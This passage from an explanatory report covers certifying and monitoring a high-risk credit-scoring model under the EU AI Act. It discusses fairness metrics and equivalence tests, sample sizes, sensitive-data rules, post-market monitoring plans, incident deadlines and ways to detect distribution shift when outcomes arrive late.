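Schweighofer and colleagues give certifiers a three-step procedure. The provider first chooses fairness metrics that suit the application and sets limits for them before testing, based on the harm the model's decisions cause the people concerned and on legal and ethical considerations. It then justifies any fairness intervention and assesses its effect. Finally, it records the findings in the technical documentation, where the AI Act requires information on potentially discriminatory impacts. Fraunhofer's *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* follows a similar sequence for fairness, with a risk analysis, criteria, measures and an overall assessment.

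Choosing the fairness criterion gives the provider a lot of power. A bank that has already seen the example's results could pass by choosing equalised odds, though a critic could fail the same system by choosing statistical parity. A white paper from the Austrian research centre Know-Center, written when the AI Act was still a proposal, leaves the choice to the developer and has the certifier review whether it makes sense and whether it overlooks any potential harm. Dwork and colleagues instead expect a regulator to impose the similarity measure or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they want it to be public. The unfinished European standard on bias might eventually narrow the choice.

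Until then, a sensible compromise is for the bank to propose a measure and the certifier to publish the results on the other measures as well. Customers could then see that the bank passed on equalised odds but had an approval gap of 16 points.

The choice depends partly on beliefs about the data. Equal opportunity uses past repayment as the true measure of who is creditworthy. If members of group 2 defaulted more often because lenders had charged them higher interest, the test would count the effect of that practice as a fact about the applicants. Statistical parity avoids this problem but doesn't account for real differences in the ability to repay. Hardt and colleagues prove that statistics on decisions, groups and outcomes can't settle this choice, because two situations can produce identical statistics even when they have different causes and intuitively call for different verdicts.

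Copying a limit from another setting is risky too. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) proposes standardising the procedure instead of the number. The auditor declares in advance what a fair world would look like, simulates outcomes in that world for the population under audit, and checks whether the observed disparity is unusually large compared with the simulated ones. This makes sense for the loan model, whose approval gap would be zero instead of 16 points if the two groups had equal shares of creditworthy applicants. However, somebody still has to defend the description of the fair world.

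### What an intervention costs

Developers can change the training data, the training process or the finished model's decisions. Changing the decisions is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose the bank knows only which applicants the model approved and changes some of the model's decisions at random. The table compares three ways of doing this, with group 1 first in each pair.

| Version | Approved | Creditworthy applicants approved | Other applicants approved | Approvals that are right | All decisions that are right |
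|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58%, 42% | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 93%, 86% | 90.0% |
| Approve 44 more in group 2 (ratio of 0.8) | 58%, 46% | 90%, 91% | 10%, 17% | 93%, 78% | 88.1% |
| Approve 80 fewer in group 1 and 80 more in group 2 (statistical parity) | 50%, 50% | 78%, 91% | 9%, 22% | 93%, 73% | 83.1% |
| Approve 60 more in group 1 (predictive parity) | 64%, 42% | 91%, 90% | 23%, 10% | 86%, 86% | 87.9% |

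Each intervention improves one measure but worsens another. The second row satisfies the four-fifths rule, but only about three of the 44 additional borrowers would repay, and the other 41 would get loans they can't afford. The last row achieves predictive parity by making group 1's approvals less reliable, and it widens the approval gap to 22 points.

A bank would normally do better than this, because it has scores and could approve the refused applicants who came closest to the cut-off. The best models it can build lie on the performance-fairness frontier, where neither accuracy nor disparity can improve without worsening the other. A model off the frontier can improve on both. Schweighofer and colleagues note that ensembles usually offer better combinations of accuracy and fairness than their individual members.

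The requirements determine which part of the frontier is acceptable. If the bank needs more than 90% accuracy and an approval ratio of at least 0.8, it may be that no model satisfies both, in which case the certifier should refuse the certificate. The bank could then collect more informative data, which might move the frontier. It could also argue for a different limit, but it would have to give reasons and take a new test on fresh data.

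### Who has to prove what?

Suppose the bank chooses equal opportunity with a limit of five points and tests 100 creditworthy applicants from each group. The model approves 92 from group 1 and 84 from group 2. A conventional test starts by assuming there is no gap. The p-value, counting gaps in either direction, is 0.08, so the eight-point gap is not significant at the 5% level.

The 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 15.5 points, so the true gap could be three times the limit, and the result is not evidence of a small gap. A bank that wanted to pass such a test would have a reason to keep the sample small. With 50,000 creditworthy applicants per group, a gap of one point would be highly significant and fail the test, even though it is well within the limit.

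Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, instead use an equivalence test, a method that drug regulators use to establish that two medicines work alike. If g is the true gap, the hypotheses are

H₀: |g| ≥ 5 points (the gap is too large)

H₁: |g| < 5 points (it is within the limit)

The model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 points, which keeps the risk of a false pass at 5%. It fails if the whole interval lies outside those limits. Any other result, such as the bank's interval of 0.5 to 15.5 points, is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass.

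*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the starting assumption as a choice of who bears the burden of proof, which New York City's bias-audit law leaves open. The authorities have to prove a violation if the auditor presumes that the model complies, while the provider has to prove compliance if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. A bank that asks for a certificate is making a claim, so it should bear the burden.

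In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) design a test for a regulator that wants to fine the bank. It declares a violation only if there is strong evidence that the gap exceeds the limit. They also design more sensitive tests for early screening, where a missed problem may be worse than a false alarm. Passing either kind of test would not justify a certificate, because both start from the presumption that the gap is acceptable.

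### How many applicants are enough?

Suppose the model really does approve 90% of creditworthy applicants in both groups. To have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, the bank needs approximately

n = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 617

creditworthy applicants from each group. The 1.645 limits the risk of a false pass to 5%, and the 1.282 gives the 80% chance of a correct one. Huang and Hooker's own formula would give about 445. It takes account of only one of the two limits, though, and when the true gap is zero the estimate can miss on either side. With 445 per group, the model would pass only about 60% of the time.

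Since 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 are creditworthy, the bank needs about 1,030 applicants from group 1 and 1,540 from group 2. For equalised odds, it also needs 617 applicants who would default in each group, which raises the total to about 1,540 from each group. If the true gap were three points instead of zero, even the equal opportunity test would need roughly 2,800 creditworthy applicants per group.

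Testing statistical parity with the same limit takes about 1,700 applicants per group if the true approval rates are both near 50%. Its great practical advantage is that the bank doesn't have to wait to see who repays.

The tester must also calculate the uncertainty correctly, and Huang and Hooker found that standard methods can miscalculate it. They analysed the premiums that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for the same driver profile in 923 postal areas. Areas with a mostly non-white population paid $34 to $158 more a year than comparable white areas, and all 34 insurers failed the test for equal prices at equal risk.

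Huang and Hooker then tested for proxy discrimination, where a factor such as location stands in for ethnic origin. This test compares how strongly the factor affects prices before and after the analysis takes ethnic origin into account. The usual formula treats the two results as independent, although both come from the same prices, and it flagged no insurers. The corrected formula found a significant effect for all 34, and for 16 the effect also exceeded the limit Huang and Hooker had chosen. They present the data as an illustration, since it describes areas and not individual customers, and the industry disputes the measure of risk. But the test plan should specify the formula before anyone sees the data, because the choice can change the result from none to 16.

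### Small and overlapping groups

If a group makes up 2% of the bank's applicants and half of its members are creditworthy, the bank would need about 62,000 applications to find 617 creditworthy members. At 1,000 applications a month, that takes more than five years. With only 50 creditworthy applicants from each group and identical approval rates of 90%, the confidence interval for the difference in approval rates would extend about 10 points either way. The bank can include every available member of the small group in the test, or the certificate can state that there was too little information. Leaving the group out without comment would be misleading.

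Tests that compare large groups can also miss disparities between smaller groups within them. Suppose the model approves 95% of creditworthy young men and older women, but only 85% of creditworthy older men and young women. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 90% for men, women, young people and older people. Tests by sex and by age would both find no gap, although the approval rate for young women is 10 points lower than for young men.

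Testing combinations solves this but requires many more tests. Two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic origins make 40 groups, many of them tiny. If the model has to pass every test, the tester again needs no correction for false passes. An auditor looking for violations does need a correction, because some groups will appear to show violations by chance. Tang and colleagues limit the expected share of false alarms among the groups they flag. Their proof applies to groups that don't overlap, so it would cover the 40 combinations but not a list that contained both "women" and "young women".

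### What can be proved?

The methods for proving robustness can also show that changing one field never changes a decision. The bank could use them to prove that its model ignores an applicant's sex. If the form doesn't ask for sex, the proof is trivial, and the approval rates for the two sexes could still be 58% and 42%.

Individual fairness leads to a more useful guarantee. It requires that two applicants' chances of approval differ by at most d, the difference between the applicants. If each applicant in group 1 is paired with one in group 2 so that the average d is as small as possible, the groups' approval rates can't differ by more than that average. With an average of 0.04, the gap is at most four percentage points. Dwork and colleagues call this average the Earthmover distance, and they prove that individual fairness guarantees statistical parity only when the distance is small.

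Ordinary models don't satisfy the condition. The simple loan model from the robustness proofs approves an applicant with 10 points and refuses one with 9.9, so two nearly identical people have approval chances of 100% and 0%. To meet the condition, the bank would have to make borderline decisions partly at random, which customers may find hard to accept. The bank would also need agreement on d, which Dwork and colleagues consider one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

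Newer methods give statistical bounds, which need neither random decisions nor an agreed d. Tang and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the true disparity with, say, 95% confidence, and describe it as a numerical certificate of a violation. The bank needs an upper bound, which it can read from the confidence interval in an equivalence test. Tang and colleagues' guarantee relies on a large-sample approximation, so it is least dependable for the small groups that auditors often worry about.

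A statistical bound covers only applicants like those in the sample, but simple arithmetic can extend it. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of applicants. A group's approval rate therefore can't change by more than this distance when its applicants change. If the approval gap is at most three points today and each group shifts by at most 0.02, the gap can't exceed seven points. The bank can't know future shifts, so it has to monitor them, and the seven-point bound holds only while each group's shift stays within 0.02.

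### How the measures fit EU law

EU law forbids both direct and indirect discrimination but has no four-fifths rule. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. For loans, the EU's directives cover sex and ethnic origin, and national laws may go further.

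The measures can help show a disadvantage, but none of them tests whether it is justified. The 16-point approval gap might be lawful if the bank needs the model to assess credit risk and no less harmful method would work. A bank with no gap could still have discriminated against an individual applicant. Know-Center quotes legal scholars who see a "clear gap" between statistical fairness measures and the context-sensitive approach of the European Court of Justice.

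Some interventions may create legal problems. Hardt and colleagues' method achieves equalised odds by adjusting decisions according to the applicant's group, for example with a different cut-off for each. An applicant refused under the stricter cut-off could reasonably complain of direct discrimination. In 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though the rule required statistical evidence of different risks. Changing the training data is probably safer, because the same model then assesses every applicant.

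### Sensitive data and Article 4a

To compare groups, the bank has to know who belongs to each one. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin, religion and health are among the "special categories" that EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias.

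The July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. It now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the preamble, this is because bias can also arise from the way deployers use a system, or in systems that are not high-risk. The permission already applies, so the bank can prepare for the high-risk requirements before they take effect in December 2027. The article does not require the newly included organisations to look for bias.

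The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The bank must limit re-use, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, restrict and record access, and document why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The ban on other parties receiving or otherwise accessing the data could also obstruct certification. The article's permission covers providers and deployers, not certifiers, so on a strict reading an independent tester could not look at the ethnic origin of the bank's applicants. The tester might have to write the analysis program for the bank to run, receive only the totals, and trust the bank to use the right records. Deleting the data also makes it harder for a second auditor to check the result.

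The bank may not have data on applicants' ethnic origin. It could ask them, though some will decline, or infer it from names and addresses. Errors in the inference tend to make disparities look smaller. If the two groups are the same size and the bank misclassifies a random 10% of each, a true approval gap of six points will be measured as 4.8, which is below a limit of five.

### Can fairness be certified at all?

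One view is that fairness can't be turned into a pass-or-fail test, because there is no agreed property to certify. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and stresses that a tool can meet a statistical criterion and still do disproportionate harm, depending on how it is used. Know-Center adds that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and change over time, and concludes that nobody can certify an application as fair in general.

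It nevertheless argues that certification is possible if the certificate states that the application is "fair in the following sense" and explains the definition clearly. Supporters can point out that other certificates are also limited in scope. For example, a coffee pot's electrical safety certificate doesn't cover every way the pot could be unsafe.

The narrower view is more convincing about the test itself, because whether the gap in approval rates between creditworthy men and women is below five points is a factual question that an equivalence test can answer. The word "fair" is risky because customers will probably understand it more broadly than any definition in the small print. The bank's certificate would be more accurate without it. The certificate could name the groups, the measure, the limit and the period the applicants came from, and list the measures on which the model did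 worse.

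## What must providers and users do after a system is certified?

If the bank bought its loan model from a software firm, the AI Act treats the firm as the provider and the bank as the deployer, and both have duties for as long as the model is in use. These duties apply from December 2027, when the rules that make the model high-risk take effect, whether or not anyone has certified it. The articles described here come from Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act.

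### Before the model makes its first decision

The firm must write a post-market monitoring plan for collecting and analysing data on the model's performance in use. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so the firm needs it before release. The firm must also register the model in a public EU database and keep the entry up to date, including whether the model is still in service.

The bank has to assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights. Most private companies are exempt from this, but not those that use AI to judge creditworthiness. The bank describes who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the model and how applicants can complain. It sends the results to the supervisory authority and updates the assessment if the facts change. For example, it should update the assessment if it starts advertising to small businesses,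 because that changes who is affected.

### While the model is in use

Article 26 requires the bank to follow the firm's instructions and to put competent people with enough authority in charge of oversight. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using the system. As far as it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the model's purpose. It must monitor how the model operates and, "where relevant", inform the firm.

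A bank that complies with EU financial law on internal governance automatically meets the deployer's monitoring duty. It is unclear whether this also covers the duty to inform the firm, which the Act sets out in the same paragraph. If the bank had built the model itself, complying with financial law would also meet most of the requirements for a quality management system, but not those on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The bank could still build the post-market monitoring plan into its existing procedures.

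The firm and the bank must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months is too short for loans, because if a borrower defaults after 14 months and the log is gone, nobody can check what information the model used. Banks must keep their logs with the records that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

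### When something goes wrong

If the firm has reason to think the model no longer complies with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the model and tell the bank. If the bank has reason to think the model threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the model and inform the firm and the supervisory authority. For a bank, that authority is normally the financial supervisor.

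Article 73 sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider generally has at most 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

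Suppose that on 1 March 2028 the bank discovers that the model has been refusing people who had taken parental leave, most of them women. If this is unlawful discrimination, it is a serious incident, and the bank must immediately tell the firm and then the supervisor. The firm must report as soon as it establishes that the model probably caused the problem, and within 15 days at the latest, which here means by 16 March. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so if the bank waited ten days to tell the firm, the firm could have only five left. The firm may send an incomplete report first. It must also inform the authorities before it changes the model in a way that could obscure the cause, so it should keep an exact copy of the faulty version.

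A gradual loss of accuracy is harder to classify. If the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 86% because more self-employed people applied, the bank would lose money and refuse more good customers. This might not meet any part of the definition, so it would have to be detected through the monitoring plan.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, almost two months late. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and how the duty to report one fits with other EU reporting rules. Companies could comment until 7 November 2025. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted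 a final version.

### What goes into a monitoring plan?

The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, but the July 2026 amendment removed this requirement. The law firm Steptoe explains that providers still need a monitoring system and plan, but the Commission now only has to issue guidance that includes a template. The European Parliament and Council describe the template as voluntary and argue that the change lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

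This guidance does not seem to be out yet. The European Commission's *Article 72*, an online copy of the amended article, gives the deadline as 2 September 2027. The duties for loan models begin only three months later, so a careful firm will have to draft its plan without the template.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide that the firm could use in the meantime. The guide predates the amendment, and AESIA said it would update it once the amendment passed. The guide builds a plan around indicators, which are measurements with an acceptable range and an explanation of what a value outside that range means. For example, a blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL becomes an indicator for an insulin pump when someone adds that the acceptable range is 70 to 99 and that a higher reading means the patient needs a closer look.

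AESIA recommends that providers use their risk assessment to choose indicators. These can cover the model's behaviour, its computing infrastructure, users' actions and security. Software records the indicators and alerts the responsible staff when one goes outside its range. Some indicators, such as the average income on application forms, are available immediately. Others, such as the error rate, may have to wait for periodic checks because nobody yet knows whether the decisions were right.

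AESIA also wants providers to keep a history of results. If accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then to 99.2%, the trend is a warning even though every result passes a minimum of 98%. An unexplained improvement can be a warning too, because it may come from a feedback loop in which the model learns from its own earlier decisions.

For each check, the plan should state its purpose, how often it is done, who is responsible and how they record the result. The plan should also list staff training and include a draft incident report. The report would cover what happened, when it began, how many systems it affected and what staff have done so far, with extracts from the logs.

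The guide's structure is more useful than its numbers, which AESIA offers only as examples. One row of its list sets a maximum error rate of 10%, while the next sets a minimum accuracy of 85%, which allows an error rate of 15%. The guide also explains "96% accuracy" to mean that the system was right about 96 of every 100 employees it recommended for promotion, but accuracy should also count the employees it didn't recommend. A bank that made the same mistake would monitor only its approvals and overlook the good customers it refused.

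### A specimen plan for the loan model

The firm and the bank could agree on a plan like this one, which uses the requirements from the earlier examples:

| Indicator | Checked | Alert | Responsible | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are self-employed | Weekly | Above 15% | Bank's credit risk manager | Tell the firm; above 20%, loan officers decide these applications |
| Applications flagged as unfamiliar | Monthly | Above 5% | Firm's lead engineer | Look for a new type of applicant or a fault in the form |
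| Wrong approvals as a share of applications | Monthly, as outcomes arrive | Above 1.5% | Bank's credit risk manager | Find the cause; above 2%, stop automatic approvals |
| Accuracy, including a control sample | Every six months | Below 91% | Independent tester | Firm finds the cause; below 90%, bank stops using the model |
| Gap in approval rates between creditworthy men and women | Yearly | Above 3 points | Bank's compliance officer | Firm investigates; at 5 points, it corrects or withdraws the model |
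| Complaints of discrimination | On receipt | One credible complaint | Bank's compliance officer | Tell the firm the same day; decide whether to report an incident |

The alerts come before the limits so that there is time to act. With 15% of applicants self-employed, for example, the model's expected accuracy is still 91%, one percentage point above the requirement. The bank can count self-employed applicants every week, but it may take more than a year to learn who defaults. Small samples will sometimes cross these thresholds by chance, so the plan also needs statistical rules for deciding when an alert reflects a real change.

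The control sample covers people whom the model refused, since their outcomes are otherwise unknown. For a system that recommends promotions, AESIA suggests letting human resources staff assess some employees without it and comparing the results. For loans, the same comparison would show only how often the model agrees with loan officers, who can also be wrong. The bank would learn more by lending to a few refused applicants chosen at random.

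The plan should also name someone at the bank who can switch the model off without the firm's permission, and specify who decides on applications once it is off.

### Who comes back to check?

Some systems, such as certain biometric ones, need a certificate from a notified body. That body must periodically audit the provider's quality management and may retest the system during these audits. The Act doesn't specify how often the audits must happen.

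If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, Article 44 requires it to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, depending on how serious the problem is. The provider can avoid this by correcting the problem by a deadline the body sets, and can also appeal. Notified bodies must tell each other about the certificates they refuse or withdraw, which makes it harder for a provider to hide a failure by going to another body.

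A certificate lasts four or five years, and the notified body can extend it only after a new assessment. If the notified body loses its designation, the certificate generally stays valid for nine months, as long as the national authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 has a more definite timetable. Certifiers normally carry out a surveillance audit every year and a full reassessment every three years. They audit the management system rather than the model, so the bank could pass even if the loan model's accuracy had fallen to 86%, as long as its staff had noticed the fall and followed the bank's procedure. The annual audit still makes it more likely that somebody is following the monitoring plan.

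AI medical devices in the United States are subject to the same general reporting rules as other medical devices. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days about a death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

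These rules give users a clearer duty to pass on information than the AI Act, which requires it only "where relevant", but they depend on somebody noticing that the device contributed to the harm. If a scan-reading model starts to miss slightly more tumours, each case may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. The FDA can order manufacturers of some devices to carry out further surveillance, but the reporting rules don't require anyone to measure accuracy regularly. Article 72 is stronger here because it requires providers to collect performance data even if no one has reported harm.

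### Gaps in the duties

The firm has the main duty to monitor the loan model, but only the bank knows who applied, who repaid and who complained. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and the Act requires a written agreement between a provider and its component suppliers but not between a provider and its deployers. The firm should therefore make sharing monitoring data a condition of sale. Monthly totals would be enough for most rows of the specimen plan and would raise fewer privacy problems than individual records.

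The firm must also not rely on averages across its customers. Suppose ten banks use the model on 1,000 applications each, and it is 92% accurate at nine of them but only 86% accurate at the tenth. The overall accuracy is 91.4%, which passes, even though the tenth bank's applicants face more errors.

Another gap is that nobody outside the firm has to check a self-assessed system later. The supervisor can obtain the firm's documentation, its training and test data and, if other evidence isn't enough, its source code. Public bodies that enforce equality law can ask the supervisor to organise a test if the documents aren't enough to establish whether the model discriminates. These are strong powers, but an authority needs a reason to use them, and a slow decline in accuracy may not provide one. A voluntary certificate could help if it required a new test every year.

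The Act also sets no performance level below which a provider must withdraw a system. Providers have to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so the bank can tell when the model falls short of what the firm promised. But the duty to correct or withdraw depends on whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The firm could argue that 88% is still appropriate, so it is hard to decide when accuracy has fallen far enough to break the rules. Once the supervisor has found that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can demand correction within at most 15 working days, then ban or recall the system if the provider does too little.

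The exemption for models in service before December 2027 also covers monitoring plans, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. But a model that stays the same for years is particularly likely to become outdated as its applicants change.

### Stricter duties or lower costs?

Stricter rules might close these gaps, such as compulsory data sharing between deployers and providers, fixed dates for outside tests and a set threshold for withdrawing a system. The main argument against them is cost, especially for small companies. The European Commission estimated in its proposal for the amendment that the changes would save about €297 million to €433 million. That figure covers the whole proposal, so it doesn't show how much dropping the binding template would save. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no alternatives worth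 comparing.

A template mostly affects paperwork, and a good one might have saved small firms work. Finding out whether the model's decisions were right is likely to cost much more. In the running example, 80 of every 1,000 applicants would default and the model makes 80 mistakes, so half of the people it refuses would have repaid. If the bank lent to ten refused applicants a month as a control sample, about five would default. At a loss of €6,000 each, that would cost the bank €360,000 a year, less the interest from those who repaid. Those who defaulted would also be left with debts they couldn't pay. A law requiring every lender to do this would be hard to justify, although a large bank might find the information worth the money.

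The law could require each provider to state in its monitoring plan the performance level at which it will withdraw the system, and to share that figure with deployers. A single level for all high-risk systems would not make sense, since 90% accuracy might be good for a loan model and terrible for a medical device. The requirement would add very little work, because a provider that tests its system properly has already set a minimum. Some providers would choose a low figure to protect themselves, but a deployer such as a bank could see that before buying.

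## How can a deployed system be monitored when correct answers are late or missing?

The monitoring plan for the loan model depends on knowing which decisions were right, but the bank finds this out late or never. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* that consumer loans take 12 to 36 months to reach an outcome. A refused application never has one. Application forms arrive every day, so most monitoring methods start with the inputs.

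### Watching the inputs

The usual measures of how far inputs have moved are the Population Stability Index (PSI) and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, according to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). The PSI sorts applicants into categories and compares the old and new shares:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the self-employed go from 10% to 40% of applicants, the index is 0.54. A common rule of thumb is to raise an alarm above 0.2, but that threshold isn't based on any particular model's accuracy. The loan model's accuracy falls to its 90% limit when 20% of applicants are self-employed, and the index is then only 0.08. The index reaches 0.2 when the share is about 27%, and accuracy is already below 89% by then. It is better for the bank to base its alert on the model's accuracy in each group, as the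 specimen plan did.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works for numeric fields such as income. For every amount, it compares the share of earlier applicants who earn less with the share of new applicants who do, and takes the largest gap. With 1,000 applications in each sample, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. If the bank tests 20 fields and applies the Bonferroni correction, the gap in any one field must be about 8 points to be significant.

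With 100,000 applications in each sample, a gap of 0.6 points is enough for a statistically significant shift when testing a single field, so a large lender will find significant shifts almost all the time. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

### Compressing the data first

Testing one field at a time misses changes in combinations. Incomes and debts might each look the same as before while more of the high earners now have high debts. Testing each field separately also works badly for photographs, which contain many thousands of values. Testers therefore often compress each input to a few numbers before comparing the old and new samples. They can run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number, correcting for the number of tests, or a single kernel test on all of them. A kernel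 test measures whether new inputs resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones. Testers shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

The standard comparison of these methods is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). It used two image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10, and ten kinds of shift, such as added noise, rotation and the removal of one digit. The shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table gives the share of shifts that three of the combinations detected at the 5% level:

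| New images | Classifier's outputs, separate tests | Raw pixels, separate tests | Untrained compression network, kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | Not run |

The best compression overall was the classifier's own output, the probabilities it gives to the ten possible answers, which anyone running a classifier already has. The loan model has only one output, though, so a shift that left the distribution of its scores unchanged would go unnoticed. The best method detected more than half of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect more than half of the small ones.

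Later results are less encouraging for these tests. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend training the compression step to make the kernel test as sensitive as possible. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) evaluated a test of this type in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, giving each method 50 images from a second CIFAR-10 test set, on which models are known to do worse. The trained kernel test raised an alarm 5% of the time and the classifier-output method 12%. The significance level allowed 10% false alarms, so neither did noticeably better than chance.

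Nguyen and colleagues' own method instead keeps a range of plausible versions of the model's last layer and measures how often the version that disagrees most with the main model does so on familiar data. It raises an alarm if the disagreement rate on new data is unusually high by comparison. It detected the CIFAR-10 shift 74% of the time, and a shift between hospitals in images of lymph node tissue 99% of the time. On heart disease records it averaged 69%, but results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 33 points) that a hospital could not rely on any single run.

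### How far can a shift raise the error rate?

Schweighofer and colleagues give a bound that connects the two:

|error on new inputs − error on old inputs| ≤ d(old, new)

Here d is the total variation distance, which also appeared in the fairness bounds. A distance of 0.10 means that a tenth of the probability has moved from some inputs to others. If the model has a certified error of 4%, its error on the new inputs is then at most 14%. The error reaches 14% if the model was right about all the inputs that disappeared and is wrong about all those that replaced them.

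The actual error can be far below the worst case. When the self-employed go from 10% to 40% of the bank's applicants and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.30. Under the bound, the loan model's error could rise from 8% to as much as 38%, but it actually rises to 14%. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, the bank would need to keep the distance below 0.02, and few lenders could do that for long.

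The distance is also hard to measure. For example, if a form has ten yes-or-no questions and all 1,024 combinations of answers are equally common, two samples of 1,000 forms from the same source would still look about 0.5 apart, because most combinations appear at most once in each sample. Compressing the data makes the distance easier to estimate, but it can hide differences, so the estimate may be too small to use in the bound.

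More seriously, the bound assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers does not change. When the local employer cut its workers' hours, the application forms looked the same as before. The distance was therefore zero, but the error rose from 8% to 11.6%.

Solozobov demonstrated this blind spot on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years by Lending Club, a US lending platform. Artificial changes to the inputs raised the PSI by up to 1.84. Changes to the outcomes alone did not affect any of the four monitors, because none of them uses outcomes, so a lack of alarms should not be treated as evidence of accuracy. Ordinary drift also pushed the combined alarm to its maximum in the later years, which suggests that a monitor that always compares new applicants with the original ones may eventually sound an alarm all the time.

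### Harmful and harmless shifts

A shift is harmful if it makes performance worse by more than a tolerance set in advance. This is hard to judge by eye. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, fed altered digits to a network trained on clean ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently raise the error by more than the tolerance of 10 points. Moving the digits within the frame did, although to a person that looks like the mildest change. Rabanser and colleagues found that MNIST's standard training and test images differ significantly, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but that this difference does not harm the classifier's performance.

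The direct solution is to label some new cases, which Schweighofer and colleagues recommend whenever a monitor detects a shift. For the system that looks for scratches in paint, an inspector could label 200 new photographs in an afternoon. Twenty-eight errors would be just enough evidence, at the 5% significance level, that the system's error rate had passed 10%.

Rabanser and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then labelling the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. But these inputs are probably harder than average, so the method is better for raising an alarm than for estimating the error rate.

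Nobody can know from a new loan application whether the borrower will default. The closest substitute is an early sign of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first three months, and the bank can use old loans to check how well this predicts default. But the sign may become less reliable. For example, if the government let borrowers postpone payments during a recession, missed payments would fall while the number of people heading for default rose.

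### Estimating the error without answers

One popular method estimates the error rate from the model's own confidence. If the model approves somebody to whom it gives a 95% chance of repaying, the estimated chance that the decision is wrong is 5%, and the average of these chances over all decisions is the estimated error rate. This requires good calibration. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes spoils calibration, and that the method then typically overestimates performance. After the employer's cuts, the method would still give an error rate of about 8%.

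Another method reweights old applicants to match the new mix. If the self-employed have gone from 10% to 40%, the bank gives each self-employed person in its old test data a weight of 4 and each salaried person a weight of 2/3. The estimated accuracy is then 86%, which is correct in this example because only the mix changed.

Reweighting can misjudge a model's performance if the records change but people's behaviour doesn't. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, or because a database fault sets their activity to zero. Reweighting estimated the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) to within 0.01 on average when people really listened less, but was off by 0.16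 when the fault caused the drop.

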